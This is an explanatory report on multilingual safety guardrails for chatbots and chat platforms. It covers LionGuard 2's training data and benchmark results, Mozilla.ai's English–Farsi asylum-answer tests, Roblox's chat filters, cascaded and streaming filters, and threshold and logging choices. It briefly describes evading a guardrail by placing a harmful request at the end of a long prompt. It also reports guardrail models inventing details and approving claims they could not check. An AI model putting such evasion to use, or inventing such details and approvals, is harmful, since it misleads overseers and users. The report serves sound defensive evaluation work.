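Large platforms rarely publish error rates for individual languages. Teams that build a guardrail for one group of users often publish more, including details of its training data, speed and failures. One of the fullest accounts comes from Singapore, whose official languages are English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

### LionGuard 2 and its training data

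GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, built LionGuard 2 for public-sector developers whose chatbots and other text services must handle Singlish as well as the country's official languages. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an OpenAI embedding model converts each text into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, and a small classifier turns those numbers into scores. GovTech trained only the classifier, which has 0.85 million parameters, compared with eight billion for Llama Guard 3. The classifier gives one overall score for unsafe text and separate scores for six kinds of harm. Four of the six have two levels of severity, so a service could block calls for violence against a group but only warn about stereotypes.

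The training set has 26,207 texts, far fewer than PolyGuard's 1.91 million. About 78% of the 26,207 are comments from Singaporean web forums. A language model rewrote some other comments as chatbot requests, and public English datasets supplied the rest. Three language models labelled every text, and the team discarded any text on which the models disagreed.

The local texts made the biggest difference. A classifier trained only on Singaporean comments had an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for one trained only on public English data and 81.5 for one trained on both. A classifier trained on Singlish scored 50.9 on the Tamil part of RabakBench, but 23.1 after the team added machine translations of its training data into Malay and Tamil. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translator removed some of the toxicity or missed the context.

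The released version therefore has almost no training texts written wholly in Chinese, Malay or Tamil. It relies on the embedding model to represent similar meanings similarly across languages, so its performance depends heavily on which embedding model is used. When the team replaced OpenAI's model with one from Cohere, F1 on RabakBench fell from 78.4 to 38.9 in Malay and from 66.6 to 3.8 in Tamil.

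### Seventeen benchmarks and 391 handwritten cases

Tan and colleagues compared LionGuard 2 with its predecessor and six other systems on 17 benchmarks, counting each language separately. It had the highest F1 on 12 of them. These are ten of the results:

| Benchmark | LionGuard 2 | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| RabakBench, Singlish | 88.1 | 69.6 (AWS) |
| RabakBench, Chinese | 87.8 | 69.7 (OpenAI) |
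| RabakBench, Malay | 78.4 | 74.0 (Google) |
| RabakBench, Tamil | 66.6 | 73.4 (Google) |
| SGHateCheck, Tamil | 64.5 | 75.3 (Azure) |
| SGToxicGuard, Tamil | 71.5 | 87.6 (Llama Guard 3) |
| BeaverTails, English | 73.7 | 76.4 (AWS) |
| OpenAI Moderation, English | 70.5 | 82.2 (Llama Guard 3) |
| SORRY-Bench, English | 73.7 | 62.5 (Llama Guard 3) |
| SimpleSafetyTests, English | 100.0 | 98.0 (Llama Guard 4) |

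The Chinese and Malay headings for RabakBench appear to be swapped in the paper's main results table, since they are the other way round in the paper's embedding comparison and in the original RabakBench results.

LionGuard 2 scored highest on two general English tests, but both contain only unsafe prompts, so they can't measure how often it wrongly flags safe text. On the two English tests that include safe texts, another system did better. LionGuard 2's large lead on RabakBench is also less impressive than it looks, because GovTech built both the guardrail and the benchmark, using the same harm categories, similar forum comments and labelling models chosen in the same way.

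LionGuard 2 did less well on a test written by native speakers of Chinese, Malay and Tamil. It judged 276 of the 391 cases correctly (70.6%), while Azure judged 284 correctly (72.6%). LionGuard 2 was the most accurate of six systems in Chinese (85.5%) and Malay (79.5%), but in Tamil it was right on only 44 of 108 cases (40.7%). The test is a poor measure of wrong flags because 309 of the cases are unsafe. A filter that flagged everything would have been right 79% of the time, more often than any of the six systems.

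LionGuard 2's scores can also contradict one another. On RabakBench's Singlish texts, the overall score flagged 10% of texts for which no category score crossed the threshold. The team kept the separate overall score because it improved F1, but a moderator who received one of these flags would not know why the text was flagged.

### Speed, cost and government use

On a single ordinary processor, the embedding step handles about 250 tokens a second and the classifier about 15,000. Tan and colleagues report 300 tokens a second for the whole system, but if the two steps run one after the other, the combined rate would be about 246. At that rate, a 20-token chat message would take 0.08 seconds and a 1,000-token chatbot answer about four seconds. Batching texts would raise the throughput.

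Retraining the small classifier takes less than two minutes. In an early trial, fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 took 16 hours on a data-centre graphics card and gave an F1 of 89.8 on Singlish, compared with 85.8 for the small classifier. The game studio may change its rules every month, so faster retraining could easily matter more to it than those four points.

The classifier is low-cost, but it depends on OpenAI's embedding model, and a change to that model could force GovTech to retrain and retest the classifier. GovTech's *LionGuard* page now offers a version that uses Google's embeddings and a lighter one that uses an openly available embedding model. An agency can run the lighter version itself, without sending its users' messages to an outside company.

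Tan and colleagues say that LionGuard 2 is used across internal government systems through a platform called AI Guardian. An early GovTech guide described Sentinel, the platform's guardrail service, as a closed beta unsuitable for production systems, and GovTech's product page, *Sentinel*, labels it a proof of concept. But GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* reports that the commercial language models offered to agencies have Sentinel guardrails built in. Thian, in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*, describes LionGuard 2 as available to any government system that uses a language model. By November 2025, GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* listed both LionGuard 2 and Sentinel among the agency's tools.

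These accounts are good evidence that agencies can use LionGuard 2 and that some do. They don't include figures for how many applications use it, what share of messages it flags, or how often those flags are wrong.

### Asylum questions in English and Farsi

Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* examines chatbot answers for asylum seekers and the officers who interview them. It combines scenarios by Roya Pakzad with testing software by Daniel Nissani. Three language models each answered the same 30 questions in English and Farsi, producing 180 answers. Three policy-conditioned guardrails then judged each answer twice, once under a policy in English and once under the same policy in Farsi. One person fluent in Farsi and experienced in refugee research also rated the answers.

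| Guardrail | Answers judged differently under the two policies | Comparison with the human annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Glider (scores 0–4) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 0.5 to 1.8 points lower on average |
| GPT-5-nano (pass or fail) | about 27 of 180 (15%) | Failed 29 answers under the English policy and 20 under the Farsi one; the annotator failed 7 |
| FlowJudge (scores 1–5) | 3 of 180 (2%) | 0.4 to 1.2 points higher on average |

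For Glider and FlowJudge, the middle column counts only differences of at least two points. Some of the disagreement could be chance, because both ran only once and the report doesn't show how often a guardrail gives inconsistent results under the same policy. The seven human failures also reflect a lenient standard, under which an answer could break up to three requirements and still pass.

FlowJudge's scores were the most consistent across languages, but they missed a real difference in quality. The annotator gave Mistral Small's answers an average of 4.10 in English and 3.55 in Farsi. FlowJudge gave them 4.53 and 4.74, scoring the worse answers higher. A team that checked only for consistency across languages would have chosen FlowJudge without discovering this error.

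The guardrails' explanations sometimes included invented details. One from Glider cited misused names that didn't appear in the answer, and one from FlowJudge wrongly described an answer as discouraging medical help. One guardrail's explanation described a user as Syrian although the question didn't mention nationality. Such errors were more common when the policy or the answer was in Farsi.

The guardrails also approved factual claims they couldn't check. The language models gave answers of around 15 and 30 days when asked how long a rejected applicant in Milan has to appeal, and FlowJudge rated a response as clear and factual although it couldn't look up the law. Someone given the wrong deadline could lose their case, but no ordinary list of harms would include this error. Such a list would also miss advice to contact the embassy of one's home country, which is harmless for most travellers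 but dangerous for a political refugee.

### Roblox's filters for live chat

Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children, has much the same problem as the game studio, but on a far larger scale. *How Roblox Uses AI to Moderate Content on a Massive Scale* (Roblox, 2025) reports an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day. The platform's users write and speak in 28 languages, and its text filters handle more than 750,000 requests a second.

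*Open Sourcing Roblox PII Classifier* (Roblox, 2025) describes a filter that detects attempts to share or ask for personal information, such as phone numbers and social media names. Adults who want to harm children may use this information to move a conversation off the platform. The filter answers 90% of requests in under a tenth of a second. Its F1 was 94 on Roblox's own English messages but 45 on a public dataset, which labels names and numbers rather than the intention to exchange them. Both scores use the threshold that worked best on the test set itself.

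On an internal English test set, Roblox's filter caught 98% of violations and wrongly flagged 1% of safe texts. If it wrongly flagged 1% of Roblox's 6.1 billion daily messages, it would block about 61 million by mistake. The false-positive rate in live use is probably far lower, because Roblox says it detected violations in as little as 0.01% of the content uploaded in most of 2024. The rates may differ because the test texts are harder than ordinary chat or because the live threshold is higher. The published recall and F1 cover only English, and the company's voice filter covers only eight languages.

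Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) announced two changes. A large language model now judges messages that the smaller filters are uncertain about, and Roblox says the combined system reduced missed personal information by a factor of 20. The platform also began rephrasing profanity instead of replacing the whole message with hash signs, so "Hurry tf up!" might become "Hurry up!". The rephrasing works in every language that Roblox's automatic translation supports, but the announcement gives no error rates for any of them.

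Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* that some rewritten chatbot responses on sensitive subjects left out support information that a user might need. They recommend judging a moderation system by how often users get a relevant, harmless response and how often they get a harmful one. On these measures, they found no reason for every service to make the same choice among filtering prompts, filtering responses and filtering both.

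### Small models first, larger ones for doubtful cases

Roblox uses a large model only for doubtful messages because running it on every message would be too slow. *HaloGuard 1.0* recommends a similar arrangement for chatbots, in which its 0.8-billion-parameter model checks every prompt, its 4-billion-parameter model checks the uncertain cases, and people decide those that remain unclear.

*Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a video moderation system in which a small model removed 97.5% of the traffic before it reached a large one. If the large model costs 100 times as much to run per item, checking 1,000 items with the small model and 25 with the large one costs 3.5% as much as sending all 1,000 to the large model. The system still misses any violation that the small model clears, because the large model never sees it.

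A larger model doesn't necessarily correct the small one's mistakes, either. The larger HaloGuard still wrongly flags most safe Hindi prompts, so it would probably repeat many of the small model's false alarms in Hindi. Even in English, its advantage is unclear. The abstract of *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the larger model a false positive rate of 3.5%, below the smaller model's 4.3%, but a table in the same report lists the larger model's rate as 4.7%. An operator who wants to reduce wrong flags by adding the larger model as a second check would need to know which figure is right.

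### Long inputs and text already on screen

A guardrail model can read only a limited amount of text at once. If it reads only the beginning of a long prompt, a user can evade it by putting the harmful request at the end. *HaloGuard 1.0* instead divides the prompt into overlapping windows and flags the whole prompt if any window looks unsafe. With windows of 4,096 tokens that advance by 2,048, a 10,000-token prompt takes four passes. Windows of 1,024 tokens that advance by 512 would take 19 passes.

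More windows also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each of 19 windows had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, 17% of safe prompts of that length would be flagged. Overlapping windows share text, so the real figure would be lower, but a threshold that works for short messages may still be too strict for long documents. The method can also miss a harmful request whose parts look harmless in separate windows.

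Users start reading a chatbot's answer before it is complete, so HaloGuard 2.0 scores each token as it appears. Lenin and colleagues set it to stop the answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. The multilingual version needs three in a row at 0.675 or more, so it cannot stop an answer of one or two tokens, such as "Yes" to the question "Should I hit him?"

Some harmful text may already be on screen by the time a filter reacts. Suppose the filter needs 20 tokens of harmful text to detect it, and the chatbot writes 40 tokens a second. The user sees half a second of harmful text before the answer stops. That is probably too little of a weapon recipe to be useful, but it can contain an entire threat or slur. The service could delay the display by 20 tokens, but every answer would then start half a second later.

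Lenin and colleagues report that their filter takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when one high-end graphics card monitors 64 answers at once. That figure is a 23.7-millisecond step divided by 64, and each user still waits for the whole step. The filter can therefore keep up with a chatbot that writes about 42 tokens a second but would slow down a faster one. For long answers, it reads one window at the start and another at the end, so it skips part of the middle of any answer longer than roughly 4,000 tokens.

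### Local thresholds, reviewers and fallbacks

Several of these teams make the filter more or less cautious depending on the type of harm or the application. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses held-out data to set a separate threshold for each category, so that it catches more in high-risk categories and wrongly flags less in categories with many legitimate uses. In an example from GovTech's guidance, an application logs texts that score up to 0.33, warns the user up to 0.66 and blocks anything higher, though GovTech advises each team to set its own limits. The guidance also says that a guardrail with 95% accuracy makes the whole system at least 95% safe, which doesn't follow because a highly accurate filter can still miss most harm when harm is rare.

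Testing a filter on messages typical of a service shows whether its threshold suits that service. RotaVision's *sakshi-guard-mix* is a filter for English, Hindi and Hinglish that runs on the customer's own computers. The company wanted it to pass firm but lawful messages from banks about overdue loans. In a test on 800 invented examples, the filter flagged none at a threshold of 0.5. It is much weaker at its main task. Given one toxic and one safe Hinglish text, it scores the toxic one higher only 75% of the time, which RotaVision attributes to poor labels in the only openly licensed Hinglish dataset.

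A threshold that sends a manageable number of English messages to moderators may send far too many in another language. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026), code-mixing increased the share of texts sent to review and the wrong flags on harmless ones. Sending every low-confidence text to a person put 78.6% of the Tamil texts in the queue. Sending texts whose verdict changed between two versions of the same message missed less hate and required less review, but a live service would have to create the second version of each message.

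Even a short review queue needs moderators who can read the language. Roblox has several people label the same examples and treats agreement below 80% as a sign that the policy or the training may be unclear. The studio could run this check separately in each language, with moderators who speak it. If time is short, moderators should start with the items that have the highest scores, because Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores.

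For languages that a filter handles badly, the simplest fallback is a different filter. In GovTech's handwritten test, Google's filter classified 67 of the 108 Tamil cases correctly. Using it for Tamil and LionGuard 2 for Chinese and Malay would have raised overall accuracy from 70.6% to 76.5%. This estimate is optimistic because it depends on choosing the filters after seeing the results. The combination would still be less accurate than flagging everything. Where no filter works well, a service can rely on user reports and speakers of the language, or leave chat in that language switched off until it has both.

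### Trial runs and logs

In a trial run, a new filter records its decisions on live messages while the old system still controls what users see. Moderators can then read a sample of the messages the new filter would have blocked or passed, before its mistakes affect anyone. Published results from such trials are hard to find. RotaVision's model has a similar setup, since it sends flagged texts to human review and never blocks anything itself, but the company reports only test results.

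*Filter-And-Refine* reports a live experiment in which the new system handled part of the traffic. Moderation actions rose by 41% and precision by 19%. These figures suggest that the system found more violations, but they don't measure how many it still missed. A trial without enforcement can't show how users will respond once the filter blocks them, because until then they have no reason to evade it.

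The trial has to use the exact version that will go live. When RotaVision compressed its model with one common method to make it faster, the model became no better than guessing and flagged every safe text. A test of the uncompressed model would not have revealed this problem. With another compression method, the model kept most of its accuracy and processed 95% of texts in under 20 milliseconds.

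To help trace a failure like this afterwards, the studio could log each verdict's score, threshold and detected language, along with the versions of the model and policy. GovTech logs anonymised inputs from its public demonstration to improve later models, and Roblox adds decisions overturned on appeal to its training data. A guardrail's written explanation is worth storing too, but moderators should check it against the message, because Glider's explanations of the asylum answers included invented claims.

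### What teams leave out

Published cases probably make success look more common than it is, because a team that gives up on a Tamil filter, for example, has little reason to write about it. Teams also leave out some information for good reasons. GovTech withholds most of its training data because of privacy and copyright. Roblox removed details of its moderation from an answer to Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, saying they could help people get around its controls.

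Roblox says it uses AI for moderation only when it has much higher precision and recall than people working at the same scale, but it doesn't publish the comparison, overall or by language, so outsiders can't check it. A reported improvement also has no control group unless part of the service keeps the old system. If the filter appears to miss fewer phone numbers after an update, it may be better, or users may be disguising numbers in a way that neither the filter nor the people measuring it can recognise.
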